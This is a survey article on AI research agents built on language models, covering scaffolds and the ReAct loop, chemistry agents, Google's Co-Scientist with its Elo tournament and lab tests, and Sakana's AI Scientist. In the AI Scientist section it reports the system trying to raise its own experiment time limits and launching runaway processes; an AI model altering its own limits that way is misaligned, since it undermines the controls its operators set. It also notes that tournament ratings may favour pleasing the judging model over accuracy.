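# Automated research agents built on general language models

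## What a research agent is and what it is made of

An automated research agent is a computer system that carries out parts of a research project, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, running experiments or drafting a paper, with little human direction between steps. Since 2023 most such systems have been built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to continue a given text. This training lets it answer questions, follow instructions and write computer code. A general model is a language model trained for many uses, while a specialist model is trained, or trained further, for a single field or kind of research task.

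A language model on its own produces only text. It needs other software to open a database, run a program or operate a robot. Engineers call this software the scaffold, and it consists of the prompts, loop, tools, memory, search and checks that turn a model into a research system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Most builders of research agents between 2024 and 2026 took a general model and wrote a scaffold for it, so almost any result from these systems raises the question of how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

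### The loop that turns a model into an agent

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, describe this loop step by step for their chemistry agent, ChemCrow. The scaffold first gives the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's purpose and input format. Under the keyword "Thought", GPT-4 writes about the state of the task and the next step. It then writes the name of a tool after "Action" and the input for that tool after "Action Input". Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds its output to the text under "Observation". GPT-4 then continues with a new Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

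The returned observation is most clearly useful when something goes wrong. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that gave GPT-4 four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, looking up documentation and carrying out an experiment. Coscientist had to perform two standard carbon-coupling reactions with a liquid-handling robot and a heater–shaker module released after GPT-4's training data cutoff. It looked up the reaction conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a control program, but used the wrong name for one of the heater–shaker's functions. It then consulted the robot's documentation and corrected the program, and the new version ran. Chemical analysis showed the target products of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

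ChemCrow's format goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, the agent has a context cₜ, the record of all observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each next action in that context. *ReAct* enlarged the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is called a thought. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but the agent adds it to the context, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards.

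Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt of their main model, Google's PaLM-540B, instead of retraining it. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained for the game. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, the looping agent answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning from memory. In a sample of the agent's HotpotQA failures, the researchers attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including endless repetition of the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

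Researchers disagree about why the method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models did significantly better on ALFWorld with prompts that did not alternate thoughts and actions. This objection applies only to the written thoughts. Later systems have kept the cycle of action and observation but changed how the model expresses an action. In structured tool calling, for instance, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format that software can parse, without needing keywords in running text.

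A coding harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a ready-made program that runs this loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task. Many research systems use a pipeline, a fixed sequence of research stages set by the builders rather than the model, and run agents inside some of the stages. One example is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases, which always run in the same order: ideas, experiments, write-up and review.

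### What belongs to the model and what to the scaffold

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, put the division into an equation:

π_overall(aₜ | sₜ) = f( π_LLM(aₜ | sₜ), π_scaffold(aₜ | sₜ) )

The state sₜ consists of the task prompt and the run's history up to step *t*. The action aₜ is a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer. The subscript LLM stands for the large language model, and f is a function that combines the model's policy with the scaffold's.

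The model chooses each token, the word or fragment of a word that comes next. Anything that depends on training therefore comes from the model, including its knowledge of chemistry, its skill at writing code that runs, and its tendency to revise a hypothesis or persist with it. The builders' scaffold determines the wording of the prompts, which program receives each tool call, which part of the history the model receives again at each step, and the order of the work. In Coscientist's run with the heater–shaker, GPT-4 wrote both the wrong function name and the corrected program, while the builders had supplied the means of looking up the documentation.

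The same scaffold can help one model and hinder another, so the equation should not be read as a simple sum of two contributions. Yao and colleagues found this on HotpotQA. With PaLM-540B, their format beat a prompt that allowed actions but no thoughts. With the smaller 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it came last of the four prompting methods they compared. Estimating how much the model and the scaffold each contribute therefore requires running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, as Ríos-García and colleagues later did.

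They also define the agent more narrowly than many readers would expect. They count tools as part of the environment, along with the task and its scoring, so that these are the same for every agent. This suits a controlled comparison. A wider definition is more useful for describing research systems, because choosing and connecting tools is much of the builders' work, and an estimate of the scaffold's share under the narrow definition leaves that work out.

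### Two routes to a research system

A group that wants a system for research can change the model by training it, or change what surrounds the model. Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on chosen data or tasks and needs much less computation. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a model on radiological images, and chemists have fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the properties of organic molecules. *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules* mentions fine-tuning and plugins, which connect a model to outside software, as enhancements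 that some chemical uses of language models may need.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. A person, another model or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It suits mathematics and programming particularly well, because a program can check an answer or run a test. The quality of a research idea is much harder to score, which limits how directly a group can train a model for research.

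Building a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but builders can still get better results by using more test-time compute, which is computation used while the model works on a task. They can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, sample many answers and keep the most common one, or explore several versions of an experiment and continue from the best. Yao and colleagues had PaLM-540B answer each HotpotQA question 21 times and took the majority answer, which raised its score from 29.4% to 33.4%. The template-free version of the AI Scientist uses test-time compute on a larger scale, with a search tree in which each node is a version of the experimental code.

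The ReAct experiments also compare the two routes directly. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 runs with correct answers and used them to fine-tune the smaller PaLM models. The ReAct format, which had performed worst on these models under prompting, performed best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter one. Training can therefore make up for a large difference in size. But the researchers knew which runs to keep because HotpotQA comes with an answer key, which open research questions lack.

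The routes overlap. Developers of general models already use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release, so "general" refers to a model's intended range of use, not to a lack of such training. A scaffold can also give a general model access to specialist ones. For example, ChemCrow's tools include software for planning chemical syntheses, and Bran and colleagues note that the agent's plans depend on the quality of that software.

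### From explicit rules to GPT-4

The ambition is much older than language models. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments. DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that failed, all by explicit rules that a chemist could inspect. Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King and colleagues built in the 2000s, went further and ran physical experiments to test its own hypotheses about yeast genetics. Its builders, however, had engineered the logical model of the organism, the laboratory tests, the range of possible hypotheses and the hardware in advance. AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structure, replaced handwritten rules with patterns learned from data, but for one narrow kind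 of task. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, since scientists can adapt it to several problems about biomolecules. By the definition used for language models above, it is a specialist.)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and two chemistry agents, Coscientist and ChemCrow, followed within months. Both used an unmodified GPT-4 for planning and connected it to laboratory robots. ChemCrow had 18 tools and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts on an IBM robotic platform. ChemCrow also trained a small statistical model to help choose a new light-absorbing molecule. Chemists made the molecule and measured peak absorption at 336 nanometres, against a target of 369. Bran and colleagues, who built ChemCrow, acknowledge that someone with access to the same tools could probably have obtained the same results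 by using them one at a time.

Both groups tested GPT-4 with and without outside tools, with similar results. Boiko and colleagues asked several systems for synthesis instructions for seven compounds. GPT-4 with web search earned full marks on four and was the only system to pass on ibuprofen, but it did worse than some models without search on two common compounds. For ChemCrow, four expert chemists rated answers to 14 tasks. They generally preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone and found its chemistry more accurate, except on easy tasks that GPT-4 could answer from memory. They rated the quality of reasoning about the same, as expected, since the same model did the reasoning in both. The tests were small, partly subjective, and designed by the systems' builders, but they suggest that tools help most where the model lacks facts and leave its reasoning largely unchanged.

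The ChemCrow test also exposed a problem with automated grading. When Bran and colleagues had a GPT-based evaluator mark the same answers, it scored GPT-4 alone higher, whose answers were fluent and looked complete despite their mistakes. Many later builders have nonetheless used automated reviewers, which are language models prompted to score a manuscript as a conference referee would. Others check work against a rubric, a written list of conditions, or send predictions to a wet lab, where people or robots run physical experiments on cells or chemicals.

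The table compares the main systems. Several rows draw on a list in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* by Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), who argue that people always supplied earlier systems with something important, whether the problem, the search space, a score that a program could compute, a stopping point or scientific corrections along the way. In their own runs with coding agents, shown in the last row, people chose the scope at the start. Where an entry covers several years, the range runs from the first version to a later publication.

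| System | Year | Builder | Models used | What people supplied | What the system did | Who checked the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2004–2009 | King and colleagues | No language model | Logical model of yeast, laboratory tests, search space, hardware | Generated hypotheses, chose and ran experiments | Automated tests, with human interpretation |
| Coscientist | 2023 | Boiko and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University | GPT-4 | Task, chemicals, equipment, documentation | Planned experiments and wrote code for robots | The builders, by chemical analysis |
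| ChemCrow | 2023–2024 | Bran and colleagues, EPFL and partners | GPT-4 | Task and 18 tools | Planned and ran syntheses, proposed molecules | Expert chemists; a GPT-based evaluator |
| AI Scientist | 2024–2026 | Sakana AI and university partners | Several general models | Research area; code templates in one version; selection of papers to submit | Ideas, code, experiments, manuscript, review | Automated reviewer, workshop referees, the builders |
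| Agent Laboratory | 2025 | AMD and Johns Hopkins University | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview | Research idea; optional feedback at each stage | Literature review, experiments, report | Human raters; automated reviewer |
| Co-Scientist | 2025–2026 | Google | Gemini 2.0 | Research goal | Proposed and ranked hypotheses | Scientists, by laboratory experiment |
| Robin | 2025–2026 | FutureHouse | General language models | Research goal and laboratory work | Proposed and ranked hypotheses | Scientists, by laboratory experiment |
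| Kosmos | 2025 | Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse | General language models | Objective and curated data | Read papers, analysed data, wrote reports | Experts, who rated statements from selected reports |
| ScientistTwo | 2026 | Google | Claude Opus 4.8 for code and experiments | Problems from published papers, with data and metrics | Ideas, code, experiments, paper, simulated review | Automated reviewers; human referees for a subset |
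| Swarms of coding agents | 2026 | Gusev and Bernal Neira, Purdue University | Mostly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Scope, papers, process rules, computing | Chose problems; wrote proofs, code and drafts | Fresh agents; proof-checking software for some claims; the builders, in part |

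## Proposing and ranking hypotheses: Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google system that takes a research goal in plain language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. People then decide which hypotheses to test and do the laboratory work. It is unrelated to Coscientist, the chemistry agent that Boiko and colleagues built on GPT-4. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first described Google's system in a February 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, as did FutureHouse's paper on Robin.

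Every agent in the system is Google's general model Gemini 2.0 with its own set of prompts. The builders did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for the system, so whatever Co-Scientist achieves beyond Gemini comes from the scaffold and the test-time compute it uses. The design changed little between the two papers, but the *Nature* version adds tests of the system with parts removed or simplified, a non-leukaemic control in the leukaemia experiments, and tests of drug combinations.

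### One research goal and seven agents

Both papers illustrate the system with a research goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex could cause ALS. The nuclear pore complex is a ring of proteins through which molecules enter and leave the cell nucleus. Phosphorylation attaches phosphate groups to a protein, which often changes how the protein works. The request can be a single sentence or include hundreds of attached papers.

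Co-Scientist first converts the request into a research plan configuration, a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging the results. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. The Supervisor agent then sets up a queue of tasks and assigns them to six kinds of worker agent, which run in parallel. Periodically, the Supervisor counts the hypotheses produced and awaiting review, compares how well different ways of generating them work, and shifts computing time accordingly. It saves these statistics in a memory that persists between model calls and uses them to decide when to stop.

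The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers on the nuclear pore and ALS, summarises them and builds on the summary. It also has Gemini simulate a debate between experts or work out a chain of intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

Each hypothesis then goes to the Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer. The agent first does a quick review without web search to discard ideas with obvious flaws. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search, which checks whether someone has already proposed them. In a deeper review, the agent breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and checks each one separately. If one is wrong, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it or can be corrected. In another review, the agent simulates the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to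 look for points of failure. This assumes that Gemini can accurately predict how the mechanism or experiment would unfold.

The Ranking agent runs the tournament between hypotheses. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and pair related ideas in the tournament. The Evolution agent combines the leading hypotheses, simplifies them, fills their gaps from the literature, or writes hypotheses that deliberately differ from them. It adds each revision as a new hypothesis and leaves the original unchanged, so a revision can displace a good idea only by beating it in the tournament.

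Finally, the Meta-review agent summarizes faults that recur across reviews and debates. The scaffold appends this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Suppose the goal were a drug for ALS, and 90% of reviews included the concern that a candidate might not pass from the blood into the brain. The summary would include an instruction to check this in all later reviews. The builders call this learning, although it changes only the text in the agents' prompts.

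At any point, scientists can revise the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own in the tournament. At the end they receive the ranking and a research overview. In the leukaemia study described below, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. It also announces a version for individual researchers called Hypothesis Generation.

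The scaffold also screens for misuse. It rejects goals that it classes as unsafe and drops unsafe hypotheses even when the goal was acceptable. In a preliminary analysis, the builders used language models to produce 1,200 harmful goals across 40 topics, tested the goal check on them, and reported that the system passed every case.

### The Elo tournament

The Ranking agent uses the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. Let hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B. The expected score of A, which is its probability of winning when there are no draws, is

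E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The result depends only on the difference between the ratings, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, E_A is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The formula therefore gives A about a 76% chance of winning and B about 24%.

After the match, the rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

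R_A(new) = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and the constant K scales the rating change. For example, with K = 32, a common value in chess, B gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, if it wins, and A loses the same number. The ratings become 1,224 and 1,376, and A's expected score in a rematch falls to about 71%. If A had won as expected, it would have gained only about 8 points, and B would have lost the same number.

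Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1,200 points. Newer and higher-ranked hypotheses are compared more often, usually with similar ones. For leading hypotheses, the Ranking agent has Gemini simulate a debate of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability, then name a winner. For lower-ranked pairs, it uses a single-turn comparison to save computation. The debate reduces position bias, the tendency of a language model to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

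Gemini picks the winner of each match, whereas in chess the rules determine it, so a high rating means that Gemini tended to pick a hypothesis over its competitors. The winning hypothesis may be false, since all the hypotheses in a tournament may be false. Ratings from separate tournaments aren't comparable, because a hypothesis with 1,400 points may have faced strong rivals in one and weak rivals in another. The rating formula also assumes that all the hypotheses lie on one scale of strength. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can describe the results.

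The Meta-review agent's summaries of the debates also go back into the prompts that produce the next hypotheses. Later hypotheses may therefore win because they suit Gemini's preferences as a judge, without being any more likely to be true. In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating may favour qualities other than accuracy or what scientists value.

### Testing the rating against known answers and experts

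To test whether higher ratings go with better answers, the builders used the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave each question to Co-Scientist as a research goal, grouped the responses into bands of 50 Elo points, and calculated the share of correct responses in each band. Because some bands might contain more easy questions than others, they also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times on its own. Accuracy generally rose with the rating, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

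This is good evidence that the tournament can pick out correct answers to difficult exam questions. It is weaker evidence that the tournament can pick out correct research hypotheses, because the correct one may not be among the candidates or may look less convincing than a familiar one.

The *Nature* paper adds ablations, which are tests that remove or simplify one component and measure the effect. Web search made the largest difference. When the Reflection agent reviewed ideas that were already in print, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it, so without search Gemini often rated published ideas as new. Bran and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in ChemCrow, where tools helped most when the model lacked facts.

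The agents' judgement of correctness improved much less. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a correct answer receives a higher score than an incorrect one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. On GPQA, search raised the Reflection agent's AUC from 0.643 to 0.651, and in a separate test the Meta-review agent's feedback raised it from 0.629 to 0.634. The same feedback had a larger effect on the developers' own dataset, raising AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. Even with search or feedback, the reviews separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The Evolution agent's revisions had a larger effect on the answers themselves, increasing precision on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%.

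For open questions, the builders evaluated Co-Scientist mainly by its hypotheses' Elo ratings. They divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups, in the order the system produced them. The best rating and the average of the ten best both rose from the early groups to the late ones, with no sign of levelling off on a harder subset of 15 goals. Seven biomedical experts wrote those 15 goals and gave their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the output of five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But the ratings came from Gemini, whose judgments had also guided many rounds of revision to Co-Scientist's hypotheses. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also came fairly close with far less computation.

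The experts then assessed answers to 11 of the goals without knowing which system had written each one. They ranked Co-Scientist, o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. Co-Scientist also had the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say that further studies are needed to draw reliable conclusions because there were so few goals.

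### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The developers asked Co-Scientist to find new uses for existing drugs, starting from a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Six oncologists rated 78 of the proposals highly, but a clinician had already removed the implausible ones. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists then chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for the laboratory.

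The researchers exposed cultured cells to increasing doses of each drug, with three independent repeats, and calculated the IC50, the concentration that cuts cell viability by half. A lower value means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of four AML cell lines. It was much less toxic to TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells used as a control.

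A phase II trial, which the *Nature* paper cites, had already tested binimetinib in heavily treated patients whose AML carried RAS mutations, with limited success. The paper presents Co-Scientist's contribution as a different strategy, treating patients early and without molecular testing. But in a later analysis of clinical factors, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group that overlaps with the trial's. It based the recommendation on binimetinib's lack of a harmful interaction with common antifungal medicines.

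A stricter test was limited to drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence of working against AML. Experts selected three from the ranked list. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on the cells tested. The third, KIRA6, blocks the protein IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in AML, so Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea as moderately novel.

The two papers report different measurements for KIRA6:

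| Cell line | Type | IC50, 2025 preprint | IC50, 2026 *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1 (preprint), KG-1a (*Nature*) | AML | 13 nM | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | AML | Not reported | 144 nM |
| HL-60 | AML | 817 nM | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | AML | 517 nM | 1,750 nM |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemic control | Not reported | 180 nM |

A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells, so the comparison with the control line, TK6, changes the interpretation of the result. KIRA6 was clearly selective in KG-1a, where its IC50 was 18 times lower than in TK6. In NOMO-1 the difference was small, and HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than TK6. The preprint had presented nanomolar values in three AML lines as a success, but the later data support a selective effect in only one of four lines.

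The *Nature* paper also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed in two cell lines, MOLM-13 and KG-1a. Two drugs are synergistic if they do more together than their separate effects would predict, and antagonistic if they do less. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 but showed a mixture of synergy and antagonism in KG-1a. Proposing combinations is an attractive use for such a system because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly for a laboratory to screen them all.

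These experiments show that Co-Scientist can suggest compounds that affect leukaemia cells in a dish, but not how much its ranking helped, because the papers describe no comparison group of drugs chosen at random or by oncologists alone. Oncologists narrowed 30 candidates to five, so the three successes reflect their judgement as well. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns more generally that people may mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader scientific discovery. Co-Scientist's builders describe the cell tests as an initial check that does not guarantee an effect in patients.

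### Targets in liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can end in liver failure. Scientists at Stanford asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis, and which drugs could act on those changes. They selected three of the 15 top-ranked hypotheses, which led to three target proteins.

The team tested four drugs against these targets in hepatic organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. They added TGF-β, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, and used a fluorescent label to track myofibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue. They compared the results with untreated organoids and organoids given a known TGF-β inhibitor. Drugs against two of the three targets significantly reduced scarring activity without poisoning the tissue. The preprint did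 not name the drugs, but the *Nature* paper identifies one as vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved to treat one type of cancer.

The organoid experiment had better controls than the first AML tests, and human tissue is a closer model of the disease than a single cell line. But as in the AML study, experts chose which of the hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

### How phage-derived elements spread between bacteria

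In the third test, the researchers already knew the answer. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are mobile stretches of bacterial DNA that make their own capsids. They can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and identical ones occur in species as different as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how cf-PICIs cross between species but had not yet published the result.

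The researchers chose this question because a new hypothesis could take years to validate, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. They gave Co-Scientist a one-page background document and two published papers, one on the discovery of cf-PICIs and one on a computational method for finding similar elements. They then asked it why cf-PICIs, unlike related elements, occur in so many species.

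After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with tails from a variety of phages and so reach more hosts. This matched the laboratory's finding. In 2025, *Cell* published both the experimental study and the comparison with Co-Scientist, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. In the comparison, Penadés and colleagues also assessed the system's other leading hypotheses and reported that some opened new lines of work in their laboratories.

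Critics objected that the answer was already easy to infer from the published literature and that the system mostly repeated what the researchers had told it. A reader comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quoted a *New Scientist* report on the material given to Co-Scientist, which included a 2023 paper by the same team about how these elements steal phage tails to spread.

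The reply is that the 2023 paper did not contain the answer. At the time, the team thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell, which explained its wider range. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. The preprint also acknowledges that Co-Scientist drew on decades of research.

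Both sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Co-Scientist made an inference that the published papers had not made, but it was a small one, and the researchers had supplied its starting point. Gemini may also have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked the supposed limit to phages in the same cell. One question isn't enough to tell this apart from sound reasoning. Repeating the exercise with many unpublished results, including some that contradict the literature, would be a much stronger test.

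The wording of the question probably helped as well, since it specified which elements were unusual and in what respect. Fujimura (2026) describes a similar effect in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, in which a coding agent chose its own research question within an area set by one or two sentences. In one run, the instructions named computer science as the field, and nine of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about computer systems. In the next run, Fujimura removed the field and suggested societal problems, and 14 of 15 candidates were about those. Both runs used the same model, but other instructions changed too, so this was not a controlled experiment. It still suggests that much of a hypothesis may come from the person who sets the goal.

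### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Experts can judge a hypothesis quickly by reading it, as they did for Co-Scientist's 11 goals. Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford examined whether such judgements predict the outcome of the research. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field of AI that deals with human language. Some of them wrote research ideas, and a language-model agent generated more. Reviewers who did not know where each idea came from rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

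Si and colleagues cautioned that even experts find novelty hard to judge. They proposed a second study in which researchers would turn the ideas into complete projects, to see whether the difference in scores corresponded to a difference in results. Fujimura notes in his literature review that the model's ideas lost their advantage when researchers carried them out.

The studies covered one field and an earlier generation of models, and they did not test Co-Scientist. But they weaken the case for relying on ratings of written proposals, whether by people or by Gemini. An idea can look original because it ignores a practical obstacle that an experienced researcher would anticipate. Co-Scientist is especially prone to this problem because it learns from published papers, and failed experiments often go unpublished. Its builders list this lack of failed results among the system's limitations.

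The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist partly avoid the problem because they measured results in cells and organoids. But they covered only a handful of hypotheses that experts had already selected. They also lacked a matched set of human ideas that went through the same process, which is what made the work of Si and colleagues so informative.

Google has since linked Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that deposits materials from chemical vapour, as described in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026). The system designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them. Physical results can then inform the choice of the next hypothesis. In the original design, that choice depended on Gemini's debates and the scientists' comments.

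## Writing and running machine-learning experiments: Sakana's AI Scientist

Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. In machine learning, many experiments are programs that train a neural network and measure its performance, so a language model that can write code can attempt the whole project. Sakana's AI Scientist does this and produces a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference.

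The system has two versions. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original, which starts from human-written code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that writes its own starting code and explores many variants of each experiment. Yamada and colleagues cover both versions in a March 2026 paper in *Nature*.

### The 2024 version, step by step

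Before a run, a person prepares a template, a folder containing a small working experiment. One of Sakana's templates trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Its data are points on a plane that form simple shapes, including a circle and a dinosaur. The script reports the KL divergence, a measure of how much the generated points differ from the real ones. Another template trains a small language model on texts such as Shakespeare's works. Each template also contains a plotting script and a blank paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most machine-learning researchers use.

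The scaffold then prompts the model for another idea, giving it the template's code, one or two seed ideas from the builders, and an archive of all the ideas generated so far. The archive is meant to help the model build on earlier ideas instead of repeating them, and it can also include review scores from finished papers. The model returns a title, an experimental plan, and its own scores out of 10 for interest, feasibility and novelty. The prompt rules out additional datasets, so the template limits what the system can study.

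The model then checks whether each idea is novel. In up to ten rounds, it writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. Its instructions are to be a harsh critic, but also to call an idea novel if enough searching has turned up no paper that overlaps significantly. An idea can therefore pass as novel because the queries were poor.

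To run the experiments, the scaffold uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits existing code with a language model. Aider plans up to five experiments and changes the template for the first. The scaffold runs the new code with a two-hour limit. If the code crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error and tries again, up to four times per experiment. After a successful run, Aider writes notes on the results in a journal, revises the plan and edits the code for the next experiment, so each change builds on the one before.

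Aider then fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and plots, under instructions to use only real results. The system runs up to 20 more rounds of searching to find references and produce the related work section. Aider removes repetition and corrects any typesetting errors that the scaffold sends back. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

The builders ran this version with four models on three templates, requesting about 50 ideas for each combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 81 of 154 ideas into complete papers. GPT-4o completed 43, partly because it struggled with LaTeX. Lu and colleagues advertised a cost of less than $15 per paper. Dividing the total costs they later published by the number of completed papers gives about $7 to $13 for Claude, $19 to $25 for GPT-4o, and less than $1 for DeepSeek Coder, an open-weight model. The claim therefore holds for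 some models but not for GPT-4o, whose many unfinished papers raised its cost per completed paper.

Yamada and colleagues closely examined one of Claude's papers, which proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The main numbers matched the experimental logs, and KL divergence on the dinosaur shape fell from 0.989 to 0.862, an improvement of 12.8%. But because of a coding error, the detail branch did not receive the enlarged input it was meant to use. The paper also named the wrong type of graphics processor and described a rise in KL divergence from 0.090 to 0.093 on another shape as an improvement. Yamada and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

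Letting the model edit code also caused problems outside the papers. One script kept relaunching itself, so the number of running processes grew out of control. Another saved a copy of its network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. The builders acknowledge that they had done little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on.

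### An independent test of the 2024 version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the system on a topic of their own, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, wrote a template that trained a simple algorithm on a standard set of film ratings. The three researchers supplied two seed ideas, and GPT-4o added ten.

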